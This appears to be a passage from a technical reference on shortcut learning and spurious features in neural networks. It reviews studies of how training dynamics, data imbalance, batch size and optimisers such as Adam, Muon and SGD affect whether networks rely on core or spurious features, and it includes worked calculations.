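In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden neurons on fresh examples at every step, which rules out memorisation and geometric skew, as in the XOR analysis. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of one set of entries, the spurious feature is a function of a separate set, and the remaining entries are noise.

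They used two families of functions. A parity function of degree d is the product of d of the numbers, so the earlier XOR label is a parity of degree 2 with its sign reversed. A staircase function is the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term extends the previous one, so a network can learn the short terms first and build on them. Learning time grows exponentially with d for parities but only polynomially for staircases. The experimenters can therefore set the complexity of a feature within each family by choosing d.

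Qiu, Kuang and Goel tracked two quantities during training. The core correlation is the average product of the core feature and the predicted label on balanced data. It is 1 for a network that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. They measured the decoded correlation with a linear probe of the last hidden layer. They retrained only the output layer on balanced data to predict one of the features, then calculated the correlation again.

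They measured the delay by counting the epochs until the core correlation reached 0.95 (97.5% accuracy) and comparing that count with the count at p = 0.5, where the spurious feature carries no information. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one slowed learning. The strength of the spurious correlation made little difference until p passed a certain value, after which the delay rose sharply.

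They offer two possible reasons for this threshold. The spurious feature may need a minimum correlation before its initial gradient exceeds that of the core feature, and strongly correlated features may be harder to unlearn. LaBonte and Muthukumar's single-neuron formula suggests that a sharp threshold may not be needed to explain the results. Its crossing time changes little between p = 0.8 and p = 0.9, but is almost five times as long at p = 0.99. A smooth curve of this shape could look like a threshold in an experiment that samples only a few values of p. The comparison is only suggestive because the formula describes one neuron and a core feature of degree 2.

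Even at p = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. In this setting, reliance on the shortcut is clearly a property of the training dynamics, not of the converged solution, because the same run relies on the shortcut at one time and computes the core feature later. An experimenter would therefore report a shortcut only if they stopped training early.

That conclusion depends on an unlimited supply of new examples. With limited data, networks that learned the core feature more slowly also performed worse at the end of training. One likely reason is that a network can memorise a small minority group before it learns the core feature. Those examples then hardly contribute to the gradient, so the delay could become permanent. This matters for datasets with a very small minority group, such as Waterbirds.

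### Overlapping phases and separate neurons

In the XOR network, the spurious feature grows first and the core feature follows. Qiu, Kuang and Goel show that training does not always divide into such phases. When the spurious feature was a staircase function of degree 7, the core feature was one of degree 14, and p was 0.9, the network learned both features at the same time, fitting the shorter terms of each function before the longer ones. A partly trained network may therefore already use some of the core feature. This is a problem for remedies that use an early network's mistakes to identify minority examples, and the paper includes a case in which such remedies fail completely.

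In both families, individual neurons specialised, and late in training some had large weights on the spurious inputs and others on the core inputs. Almost all of the spurious neurons continued to rely mainly on the spurious inputs. The core neurons had never relied mainly on those inputs, and their weights on the core inputs grew gradually. The network thus learned the core feature mostly with neurons that it had not used for the spurious feature.

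After the network had learned the core feature, it still encoded the spurious one, which a retrained output layer could predict, particularly when the spurious feature was much simpler than the core feature. When the spurious correlation was strong, the original output layer's weights on the spurious neurons also stayed stable. Retraining the output layer on balanced data improved robustness mainly by shrinking those weights, so a network with high worst-group accuracy can still encode the spurious feature.

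Qiu, Kuang and Goel found similar learning curves on image data, including Waterbirds, coloured digits, and pictures that join a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. In the joined pictures, the core feature was whether the photograph showed a truck or a car, the spurious feature was whether the digit was 0 or 1, and p was 0.9. The similar curves make the Boolean data a plausible model of real training, but they do not show that the delays have the same size or cause, because researchers cannot set the complexity of a background as precisely as the degree of a parity.

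### When both features always agree

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, had used joined pictures of this kind with p = 1, so that both halves predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the digits among the test pictures reduced accuracy to about chance, while shuffling the photographs hardly changed it. They concluded that the networks relied only on the digit half.

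As with the brightened dogs and darkened cats, no minority examples contradict the simpler feature. The design also can't separate the effects of the training path from those of the converged solution, as a linear example shows (the arithmetic is this reference's own). Suppose the digit feature equals y and the photograph feature equals 0.1y, which makes the photograph harder to use. Multiplied by the label y = ±1, the features of every example are (1, 0.1), so gradient descent from zero weights moves in that direction at every step. After one step, the model already has the same direction as the max-margin classifier, and further training doesn't change it.

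In the same example, a test of final accuracy misses the model's small reliance on the photograph. The model's weights are in the ratio 10 to 1, so the photograph contributes about 1% of the score. Shuffling the photographs changes no prediction, while shuffling the digits reduces accuracy to 50%. Examining the raw scores would reveal the photograph's small effect. If an inner layer contained the photograph feature but the output did not use it, only a probe would detect the feature.

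In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks over several rounds with projected gradient descent, a constrained form of gradient descent that he designed to make them learn more varied features. He then used probes to look for CIFAR information in the networks' middle layers. Probes on five networks from early rounds were substantially worse at extracting this information than probes on five from late rounds. Yunis takes this as evidence that the method forces networks to learn more.

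This result does not show that ordinary networks had learned the photographs all along and left them out of their outputs. If the early rounds resemble ordinary training, it suggests they had not learned them, since much of the information that probes could read appeared only after the method had changed the training. The probe results also call for caution, because a probe can often classify images from the random features of an untrained network, which makes such a network a useful baseline.

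The additional features did not necessarily help on unfamiliar data. In Yunis's tests with linear probes under a change of distribution, ensembles trained by this method did no better than ensembles of independently trained networks. Another method, based on the similarity between pairs of examples as the networks represent them, outperformed the independently trained ensembles for images but not for language models.

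The value of p may matter more here than the choice of test. According to earlier studies that Qiu, Kuang and Goel cite, standard training builds the core feature into a network's inner layers as long as the correlation is imperfect. Results at p = 1 are therefore a poor guide to datasets such as Waterbirds, where a small minority of examples continues to move the network towards the core feature.

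### Can imbalance help?

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports that some small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, learn the core feature faster when the minority is smaller. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the minority supplies the push described above. Each input is a list of five integers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest integer is odd or even in one task, and whether the first integer is odd or even in the other.

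They trained each network on 16,384 examples for 15,000 epochs (60,000 steps) and repeated each setting with 30 random seeds. Every 100 epochs, they tested the network on 2,048 examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label and 2,048 in which it disagreed. They counted a run as successful if the network ever classified all of the disagreeing examples correctly. The table gives the share of successful runs for the task with the largest integer.

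| Network | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Imbalance helped the two-layer networks. The task with the first integer gave similar results, and networks with two layers and two heads succeeded in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs. The successful runs at p = 0.9 had two phases. At first the network followed the shortcut and got nearly every disagreeing example wrong. Then, after a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those examples rose to 100%, while its accuracy on the agreeing examples stayed near perfect.

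Chou and Hoang attribute the second phase to "shortcut saturation". As in the XOR network, the confidently classified majority stops contributing to the gradient, while the misclassified minority keeps contributing. At the end of training with p = 0.9, the minority's gradient was about 9 times as large as the majority's in one-layer, one-head networks and 17 times as large in two-layer, two-head networks. They suggest that a second layer gives the network room to learn the true rule from this signal without first unlearning the shortcut.

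The gradient ratios are weak evidence for this explanation. When the weights have nearly stopped moving, the total gradient is close to zero, so p times the average majority gradient must cancel (1 − p) times the average minority gradient. The average minority gradient is then p/(1 − p) times as large, which gives ratios of 1, 2.33 and 9 for p = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In one-layer, one-head networks, Chou and Hoang measured 1.00, 2.37 and 8.84. At p = 0.9 the two gradients also pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. A ratio near 9 is therefore expected in a run that stalls because the two groups' weighted gradients cancel. Chou and Hoang measured the higher ratio in two-layer networks at the end of training, when most of those runs had already succeeded, so it may be a result of learning the rule rather than a cause. They describe their measurements as correlations and leave causal tests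 to later work.

Another possible explanation is that the shortcut helps the network learn the true rule because it is part of that rule. This suggestion is this reference's own, and their experiments do not test it. Whether the sum is odd depends on whether each integer is odd, so a network that learns to tell whether one integer is odd has learned something it needs for all five. With balanced data, no single integer predicts the label, and the network faces a parity problem of degree 5. An imbalance adds a simple first step, like the short terms of a staircase function. In the Boolean data of Qiu, Kuang and Goel and in the XOR network, the spurious inputs are separate from the core inputs, so learning the shortcut offers no such help. This could explain why imbalance slows learning there.

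Some of the measurements fit this account. In the two-layer, two-head networks at p = 0.9, attention followed the size of the integers most closely while the networks relied on the shortcut. At that point, a measure of how well the attention output encoded odd and even numbers had already reached 0.80, and it was 0.86 when the runs succeeded, against a maximum of 0.87. The networks had thus acquired most of this encoding before they learned the rule. Putting the shortcut on a separate sixth token that does not enter the sum could distinguish between the two explanations.

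Both explanations also fit the results of a task in which the label was the remainder of the sum after division by three and the shortcut was the remainder of the first integer. The shortcut and the label would agree a third of the time by chance. When they agreed at that rate, none of the two-layer, two-head runs succeeded. The success rate was 93% when they agreed 15% of the time and 90% when they agreed 50% of the time, so agreement either below or above chance helped.

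The benefit of imbalance also depends on task difficulty. With integers from 0 to 10, all ten runs with two layers and two heads succeeded even at p = 0.5. In the main task, balanced networks of this size formed no strong shortcut but also never learned the rule. Imbalance therefore helped where balanced networks failed to learn the rule. Depth did not always help. When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest integer after division by three, a one-layer network did better than every two-layer network.

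The one-layer results are clearer evidence about the path of training. A third of the one-layer, one-head runs succeeded on balanced data, so a network of this size can represent the rule. The same weights would fit the data at p = 0.9 perfectly, but no run at that setting reached them. These networks therefore stayed on the shortcut for 60,000 steps because of training rather than a lack of capacity, though they might have left it later.

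The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at p = 0.9 succeeded at some point, but 15 of them later returned almost entirely to the shortcut and only 6 kept the rule. The success rate is therefore 70% if every run that ever succeeded is counted, but 20% if only the stable ones are. Reporting the higher figure amounts to using the test examples to choose the best stopping point. The reversals also show that learning the core feature need not be the last stage of training.

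### Smaller batches on coloured digits

Batch size can be varied to change the course of training on the same dataset. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang trained fully connected networks on red and green digits with p = 0.9. The core feature was whether the digit was below 5. Colour accounted for 25% of the variance in the images and digit class for 17%, and the networks learned colour first.

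They measured reliance on colour using pairs of images. They recorded how often the network gave different labels to images with the same digit class but different colours, and how often it gave the same label to images with the same colour but different classes. Their measure of shortcut bias is the average of these two error rates, so it is 0 for a network that uses only the digit class and 1 for one that uses only colour. Random noise in the images increased the bias, while smaller batches reduced it.

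Li, Gai and Zhang trained one network on the whole dataset at every step and another on batches of 128 images. Both reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss near zero. For each image, they then computed the change in the weights that would raise the network's output most. These changes grouped by colour in the network trained on full batches and by digit class in the one trained on small batches. This suggests that the two networks fitted the same data in different ways, but the groupings describe how images would change the weights and don't directly show what the predictions depend on.

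The test accuracies, 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones, add little evidence because they don't show how the errors were divided between the majority and minority groups. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so nine in ten belonged to the majority. The minority error rates would be 29% and 19% if every error fell on that group, but only about 3% and 2% if the errors were evenly spread. The pairwise measure is therefore the better evidence.

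Li, Gai and Zhang explain the effect with a model from evolutionary game theory. Each training example is a player that can change the network through its core part or its shortcut part. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. Once the shortcut part is ahead, an example that uses the core part gains little unless many others do the same. With full batches, every example faces the same average update, and the population settles on the shortcut. Small random batches sometimes bring many core players together, which raises their strategy's payoff and lets it spread.

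Their theorems describe the state in which this game spends almost all its time in the long run, when players rarely switch strategy at random. The results therefore concern a limit of the game rather than of the network's loss. The model assumes that the network has separate core and shortcut parts. To support this assumption, Li, Gai and Zhang retrained the output layer of a network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, once for each feature. Three neurons served the digit class and a different one served colour. The retraining used a penalty that favours solutions with few neurons, so the small number is partly a product of the method, though the lack of overlap is still informative. Li, Gai and Zhang also note that the game only approximates training with small batches.

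A simpler explanation is that the network trained on small batches took more steps. With 60,000 training images, an epoch has 469 steps for batches of 128 but only one for full batches. In the linear four-point dataset, longer training lowers the spurious share without any randomness. Although both networks fitted every training example, the comparison can't show that noise was responsible unless the two runs had similar numbers of steps.

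In a linear model trained on squared loss, batch size can affect only the path to the solution. If the model can fit every label exactly and training starts from zero with suitable step sizes, full batches and small batches both lead to the shortest weight vector that fits the data. A lasting effect of batch size in Li, Gai and Zhang's networks would therefore have to come from something this linear model lacks, such as neurons that change which features they respond to during training. Measuring the pairwise bias after equal numbers of steps, and again much later, would show whether small batches lead to a different solution or only reach the same one sooner.

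## Comparisons of optimisers

Changing the optimiser changes the path of training, as changing the batch size does, but it can also change the solution that training approaches. If two optimisers leave a network with different accuracy on the minority group, the gap may be permanent, or more training may close it. Linear models give clear examples of both. In deeper networks, the path can determine which solution training approaches, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart.

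### Margins in two norms

Adam, the default optimiser in much of deep learning, gives each weight its own step size. For every weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and then updates

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε).

The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. When a gradient changes slowly, m is close to the gradient and √v is close to its absolute value, so their ratio is about 1 or −1. Each weight then moves by about η per step, however small its gradient. Theorists often study a simplified version called sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient.

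The max-margin theorem for gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any weight. A classifier's margin in either norm is its smallest signed score divided by that norm.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam with ε = 0 approaches the largest ℓ∞ margin on separable data, whereas gradient descent approaches the largest ℓ2 margin. The theorem requires step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity, and a starting point where no gradient entry is zero. If the step size falls like t^(−2/3), the gap to the largest margin shrinks at least as fast as ln t / t^(1/3), which is much faster than the 1/ln t rate of gradient descent with fixed steps.

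A two-feature example shows how the choice of norm changes the weights. The arithmetic in this example and its variants is this reference's own. In the earlier linear version of the joined pictures, the spurious feature equals y and the core feature equals 0.1y. With weight a on the core feature and b on the spurious one, every example has the signed score 0.1a + b, which must be at least 1. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm has a = 0.099 and b = 0.990, the 1-to-10 ratio found earlier. The solution with the smallest ℓ∞ norm has a = b = 0.909, because raising the smaller weight does not increase the norm until it equals the larger one. The core feature supplies 9% of the score in the ℓ∞ solution, compared with 1% in the ℓ2 solution. If the spurious feature reverses at test time, both classifiers still get every example wrong.

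The choice of norm can change predictions when there are more features, for example when twenty core features, each equal to 0.1y, replace the single one. Under the ℓ2 norm, each weight is proportional to the strength of its feature, so the core features contribute 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 for every 1 from the spurious feature. Under the ℓ∞ norm, all the weights are equal, so the core features contribute 20 × 0.1 = 2 for every 1. Only the ℓ∞ classifier then gets a reversed example right. If instead the one strong feature is the animal's shape and the twenty weak ones are background details, only the ℓ2 classifier gets it right. The ℓ∞ margin favours many weak features over a single strong one, which helps only if the weak features are the core ones.

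The choice of norm does not always change the solution. In the earlier two-number dataset, where minority animals' shapes are m times as distinctive as those of the other animals, both norms give the same weights whenever m is at least 1.

### How long Adam stays near its own margin

Zhang and colleagues' theorem sets ε to zero, but the limit is different for any positive ε. As the loss falls, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε. The denominator in Adam's update is then nearly constant, so Adam takes steps proportional to the gradient and the weights turn towards the ℓ2 max-margin direction. Zhang and colleagues justify setting ε to zero by arguing that people seldom train long enough to reach this stage.

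Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long the two stages last when Adam uses the whole dataset at every step. For step sizes that fall like t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1, Adam starts to behave like gradient descent after a number of steps of order

(ln(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)).

At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest ℓ∞ margin. If the largest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins belong to different classifiers, the number of steps needed to come within a fixed small distance of the largest ℓ2 margin grows like a power of 1/ε. Fan and Szepesvári leave the exact power open. When the step size falls like 1/t, the time to reach the first point grows like a power of 1/ε, and the time to come near the largest ℓ2 margin grows exponentially. The second stage is so long because the weights are already large when it begins, so changing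 their direction takes a large movement, and from then on they move only logarithmically.

This reference calculates the weights in the two-feature example for Adam without momentum, with ε = 10⁻⁸, the exponential loss and a fixed small step size. The larger gradient falls to ε at about t = 18, where t is again the number of steps times the step size. The spurious weight is then 16.9 and the core weight 14.9. The spurious weight becomes twice the core weight at about t = 13 million, and five times the core weight only after t = 10⁵⁰. In the limit it is ten times the core weight, the same as for gradient descent, but no actual run would reach that limit, so the ℓ∞ margin better describes a model trained with Adam.

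Batch size also affects which solution Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) analyses Adam with one example per step and constructs datasets on which it converges to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier. On other datasets it maximises a margin in a norm that depends on the data. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, approaches the ℓ∞ max-margin classifier at any batch size. A claim about Adam's limit therefore needs to specify ε, the batch size and the data.

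### Equal steps or equal loss

Two optimisers with the same limit can be far apart at the same step and still pass through nearly the same models. In the four-point dataset, for example, both max-margin classifiers ignore the spurious feature for every p below 1. With sign descent in very small steps, the core weight grows at a constant speed, so a = t. The spurious weight grows equally fast until the pushes from the majority and the minority balance at half of ln(p/(1 − p)), and then it stops. (This solution and the comparison below are this reference's own.)

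For p = 0.9, the spurious weight b under sign descent stops growing at t = 1.10, when it reaches 1.10. Until then the ratio b/a is 1, compared with at most 0.8 under gradient descent, so sign descent relies more on the spurious feature in its first steps. Afterwards the ratio falls like 1.10/t and reaches 0.05 at t = 22, whereas gradient descent doesn't reach 0.05 until t = 5.8 billion.

Once the spurious weight has settled, each training loss corresponds to one pair of weights, whichever optimiser is used. At a loss of about 0.001, both classifiers have weights of about 6.4 and 1.1. Sign descent reaches this loss at t = 6.4 and gradient descent at t = 1,000. Sign descent would therefore show a large advantage after equal numbers of steps with the same step size, but no advantage at equal training loss.

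### The order of learning in deep linear networks

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of a layer's averaged gradient to about 1, so that the update has about the same size in every component. An exact decomposition at each step would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result with a short series of matrix multiplications. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies how equalising the singular values changes the order in which a network learns features. Its theory uses Spectral GD, a simplification of Muon with exact decompositions and no momentum.

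Their simplest network has two layers of weights, U and V, and no nonlinearity, so its output is VUx. It trains on squared loss, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The relation between inputs and targets then splits into separate components. Let s be the strength of one component in the data and σ(t) the strength that the network has learned by time t. If training starts from tiny weights aligned with the components, gradient flow follows

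dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ), which gives σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1) e^(−2st)),

where σ₀ is the starting value. Growth is slow at first because the gradient in each layer is proportional to the weights in the other. A component takes a time of about ln(s/σ₀)/(2s) to emerge, which is proportional to 1/s apart from the logarithm.

Under Spectral GD, the component's weight in each layer grows at rate 1, regardless of s, until the product of the two weights reaches s. Therefore σ(t) = min(t², s), and the component is fully learned at time √s.

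The table applies these formulas to a strong component with s = 4 and a weak one with s = 1, with gradient flow starting from σ₀ = 0.001. The values were calculated for this reference.

| Time | Gradient flow, s = 4 | Gradient flow, s = 1 | Spectral GD, s = 4 | Spectral GD, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
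| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Gradient flow fully learns the strong component while the weak one is still close to zero. Spectral GD finishes learning the weak component first, at t = 1, when it has learned a quarter of the strong one. Both methods end with the same map, with strengths of 4 and 1. Times cannot be compared across the two methods because their step sizes differ, but the order in which each method learns the components is meaningful.

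A network trained by gradient flow and stopped at t = 2 relies almost entirely on the strong component, whether that is the shortcut or the core feature. Spectral GD has no period in which the network relies almost entirely on one component, because it learns both from the start.

The formulas assume small steps. With larger steps, Spectral GD oscillates around components it has already learned, because it enlarges even a tiny leftover gradient to full size. Dragutinović and colleagues found that momentum does not stop these oscillations.

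### When the path decides the end point

The deep linear example has a single final map because its data determine that map completely. Margin theorems guarantee less for nonlinear networks. In the homogeneous networks that Lyu and Li studied in 2020, gradient descent approaches a stationary point of the ℓ2 margin problem, where, to first order, no small change to the weights reduces their norm while keeping every signed score at 1 or more. Only the max-margin solution meets this condition in a linear classifier, but many solutions may meet it in a nonlinear network, including some with much smaller margins.

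Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe extended this kind of result in 2024 to a family of optimisers, each with its own norm. For sign descent, the relevant margin is again the ℓ∞ margin. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that the stationary points in these results may also not be unique, and that the theorems do not describe which features the final network uses.

A network with two hidden neurons shows the problem (the example is this reference's own). One neuron receives a digit feature of strength 1 and the other a photograph feature of strength 0.5. For a single training example with the label +1, the score is

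v₁ max(0, u₁) + v₂ max(0, 0.5u₂).

A score of 1 is possible with u₁ = v₁ = 1 and the other weights at zero, for a squared norm of 2, or with u₂ = v₂ = √2 and the other weights at zero, for a squared norm of 4. Both solutions are stationary points, but only the first has the largest margin. Gradient descent on the same data can approach either solution, depending on the initial weights. If all four weights start at 0.1, it approaches the first solution, which uses the digit. If u₁ starts at −0.1 instead, the first neuron outputs zero, receives no gradient and never changes, so training approaches the second solution, which uses the photograph.

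Networks trained with different optimisers from the same kind of starting point can fit the training data equally well but differ on unseen data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input encoders, seven output decoders and a shared layer between them. Each encoder received the numbers 1 to 4 in its own code, and every decoder had to produce the same four target vectors. The training data contained only 14 of the 49 combinations of encoder and decoder. Gradient descent and Spectral GD both fitted those 14 perfectly. On the other 35, the network trained with gradient descent also gave the right outputs, while the one trained with Spectral GD mostly failed.

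They argue that a pathway shared by many combinations receives a larger gradient, so gradient descent learns it first. Spectral GD removes this advantage by making the updates equal in size. Both networks had already fitted the training data, so more training on the same data would probably not have removed the difference. However, the task has no spurious feature, so the result shows only that an optimiser can affect which solution a network reaches.

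A similar contrast appeared in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle in steps of various sizes. When trained with SGD, which is gradient descent on random batches, it handled a step size that was missing from the training data, but when trained with Muon it did not. This result was fragile, because SGD also failed with the cross-entropy loss or with an added standard normalisation layer.

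### Adam and SGD on six datasets

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva and colleagues report that Adam does better than SGD on six datasets with spurious features. Three of these, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, have appeared in earlier sections. In the fourth, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "not". The fifth contains pictures of digits joined to photographs, with p = 0.95, and the sixth is the Boolean data of Qiu, Kuang and Goel, with p = 0.9. The table shows averages over several runs and the variation between runs.

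| Dataset | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 74.4 ± 3.3 | 76.0 ± 2.0 |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 67.6 ± 1.8 | 77.2 ± 8.2 |
| MultiNLI | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 65.9 ± 2.3 | 71.2 ± 2.7 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 62.9 ± 1.2 | 66.3 ± 3.1 |
| Joined pictures | Worst-group accuracy (%), output layer retrained | 71.0 ± 0.6 | 84.7 ± 0.2 |
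| Boolean data | Correlation with core feature, output layer retrained | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |

The Waterbirds difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and the CelebA result for Adam varies widely. The last two rows measure what a network's inner layers contain, not what its output uses. Without retraining, worst-group accuracy on the joined pictures was 0.8% for SGD and 14.2% for Adam, so both networks still usually followed the digit when it disagreed with the photograph.

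The size of the advantage also depends on the training settings. When Vasudeva and colleagues used smaller batches, the gap on CelebA shrank from 9.7 percentage points to 0.6, while the gap on CivilComments grew from 3.4 to 25.9. In their large-batch runs, Adam performed best with much shorter running averages than usual, which make it more like sign descent.

The experiments used several stopping rules. For the four benchmarks in the first rows, the epoch and settings were chosen for the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and computing this accuracy requires group labels. Training on the joined pictures continued until convergence or for at most 500 epochs. On the Boolean data, the networks were compared at the lowest training loss that both optimisers had reached.

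The Boolean comparison is the most informative about the training path. In the four-point dataset, both optimisers pass through the same classifiers at different speeds, so matching the loss removes the difference between them. In the Boolean comparison, a large difference remains at matched loss, so Adam did not just pass through the same classifiers faster. In a smaller experiment with a similar result, Vasudeva and colleagues put a red patch on images of the digit 0 and a green patch on images of 1 and 2, trained a two-layer network until its loss fell to 0.005, and then swapped the colours at test time. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. Neither this experiment nor the Boolean one shows whether the gap would persist with much longer training.

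### What the theorems about Adam cover

The theorems in *The Rich and the Simple* concern a different problem, in which the inputs have two informative dimensions and form three round clusters. One class has one cluster on the left, and the other has two on the right, one above and one below. The best boundary is bent because it has to pass between the left cluster and each of the other two. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that in a two-layer network with fixed output weights, gradient flow turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis, which produces a straight boundary. Sign descent turns some neurons towards the diagonals, which produces a bent boundary. In simulations with a finite sample, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

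Neither dimension is spurious, since both remain informative at test time. The proofs also replace the logistic loss with a linear loss, −y f(x), under which every example keeps the same weight in the gradient however well the network classifies it. The minority therefore never gains influence as the network fits the majority, so the mechanism behind many of the results in earlier sections is absent.

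In the four-point dataset, the conclusion depends on the loss. With a linear loss and p = 0.9, the gradient always has magnitude 1 for the core weight and 0.8 for the spurious weight. Gradient descent therefore keeps the ratio b/a at 0.8, while sign descent keeps it at 1. By this reference's calculation, sign descent relies on the spurious feature more than gradient descent does at every step, whereas with the exponential loss both ratios fall to zero. The theorems support the claim that sign descent can learn more varied features, but they do not support the claim that Adam is more robust to spurious ones, so evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

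### A dim pixel and a bright one

An experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues gives a different ranking. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit. The pixel is the spurious feature, the digit is the core feature, and p = 1. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs with SGD, Muon or Adam, each at the best learning rate they had found for it. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in another digit's position.

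At the standard pixel brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on digits without the pixel. The SGD network relied on the digit alone for longer, while the Muon network was already using the pixel when its accuracy on digits without the pixel peaked. When digit and pixel disagreed, the final SGD network followed the digit more often and the final Muon network followed the pixel more often.

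With a dim pixel, SGD had the higher peak accuracy, but Muon overtook it as Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter. They saw a similar reversal when only 95% or 90% of training images had a pixel. The remaining images had no pixel, so they did not contradict the shortcut the way a minority group would.

The deep linear calculation reproduces this reversal. Dragutinović and colleagues convert the strengths of two features into a measure of how much each affects the predictions, which they call presence:

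presence of feature i = σᵢ × min(1/σᵢ(max), 1/(σ₁ + σ₂)),

where σᵢ(max) is the largest strength that the feature reaches. The formula is a heuristic, chosen so that the two values never add up to more than 1. Applied to the components with s = 4 and s = 1, it gives the following values for the core feature (this reference's own arithmetic).

| Core feature | Peak, gradient flow | Peak, Spectral GD | End, both methods |
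|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (4), with a weak spurious feature (1) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weak (1), with a strong spurious feature (4) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Gradient flow has the better peak performance when the core feature is stronger, and Spectral GD does when the spurious feature is stronger. In both cases, the two perform equally well at the end of training.

Comparing optimisers at peak accuracy assumes that someone can stop each run at its best moment. Finding that moment, which differs between optimisers, requires test images without the shortcut, or at least validation data with group labels. Taking the highest point of a noisy curve also overstates every optimiser's accuracy, especially when that accuracy fluctuates a lot. The peak shows what a run could achieve with a well-chosen stopping time, but not how well a network will perform after training for a fixed number of epochs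 or until the loss is flat.

The final accuracies are a more direct test of whether the difference lasts. In the deep linear model, both methods end at the same map, but after ten epochs the real networks preferred different features. Either they had not finished training, or the two optimisers were approaching different solutions. Dragutinović and colleagues extended the runs to 100 epochs to see whether SGD would eventually switch to the pixel too. SGD's accuracy on images with conflicting features levelled off and the digit stayed dominant, so they doubt that further training would reverse the preference. This makes a lasting difference more plausible, though the weights could still be changing direction while accuracy stays flat.

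They also fitted linear probes to the last hidden layer. Throughout training, the probes could read both the digit and the pixel perfectly from networks trained with either optimiser. The fall in accuracy after the peak therefore came from growing reliance on the pixel, not from forgetting the digit. Since probes can also succeed on an untrained network, their success is weak evidence of when the network learned the digit.

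### Reconciling the two findings

The results of Vasudeva and colleagues and of Dragutinović and colleagues can both hold, because which optimiser is better may depend on the spurious feature. In the joined pictures and the Boolean data, the spurious feature is much easier to learn than the core feature, and the deep linear theory predicts that SGD does worse. In images with a dim pixel, the digit is the stronger feature, and the theory predicts that SGD does better. Dragutinović and colleagues note that sign descent follows the same equations as Spectral GD in a simplified deep linear network, so the explanation may cover Adam as well as Muon.

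This account fits the evidence better than a general claim that Adam makes networks rely less on shortcuts. It is still incomplete, because feature strength is clearly defined for linear networks but not for photographs. For Waterbirds, nobody can tell in advance whether the background or the bird is the stronger feature for a pretrained network. The pixel experiments also lack the contradicting minority examples that eventually made networks rely more on the core feature in earlier sections.

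### Learning rates

The learning rate complicates these comparisons because it can change reliance on a spurious feature even when the optimiser stays the same. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several types of network at a range of learning rates. Their datasets included coloured digits and pairs of digits with p = 0.975, and joined pictures with p = 0.9. On test data without the correlation, accuracy tended to rise with the learning rate. Networks trained at higher learning rates also kept more of their accuracy after losing some of their neurons.

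Barsbey and colleagues computed how much each part of the input contributed to the networks' predictions during training. Networks trained with a high learning rate relied more on the core inputs, and those trained with a low rate relied more on the spurious ones. They link this effect to confident mistakes on minority examples. Misclassified minority examples also drove learning of the core feature in the XOR network.

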